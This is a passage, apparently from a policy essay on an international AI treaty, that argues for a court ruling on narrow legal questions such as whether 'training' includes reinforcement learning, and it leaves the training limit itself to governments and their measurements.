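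A court would be most useful for questions that need no secret evidence. Judges could decide whether a change made by the commission was an adjustment or an amendment, whether the accused government was entitled to vote, or whether "training" included reinforcement learning. They should not choose the limit itself, which depends on measurements and on how much risk governments will accept. A panel chosen in advance might answer within 60 days, during which the limit would loosen by a factor of about 1.5 at the tenfold rate. The old limit, or a temporary pause, could apply in the meantime. The United States and China avoid taking security matters to judges, so it would be hard to get even this limited court into the treaty. They would be more likely to accept one before its rulings could affect any company's training run.
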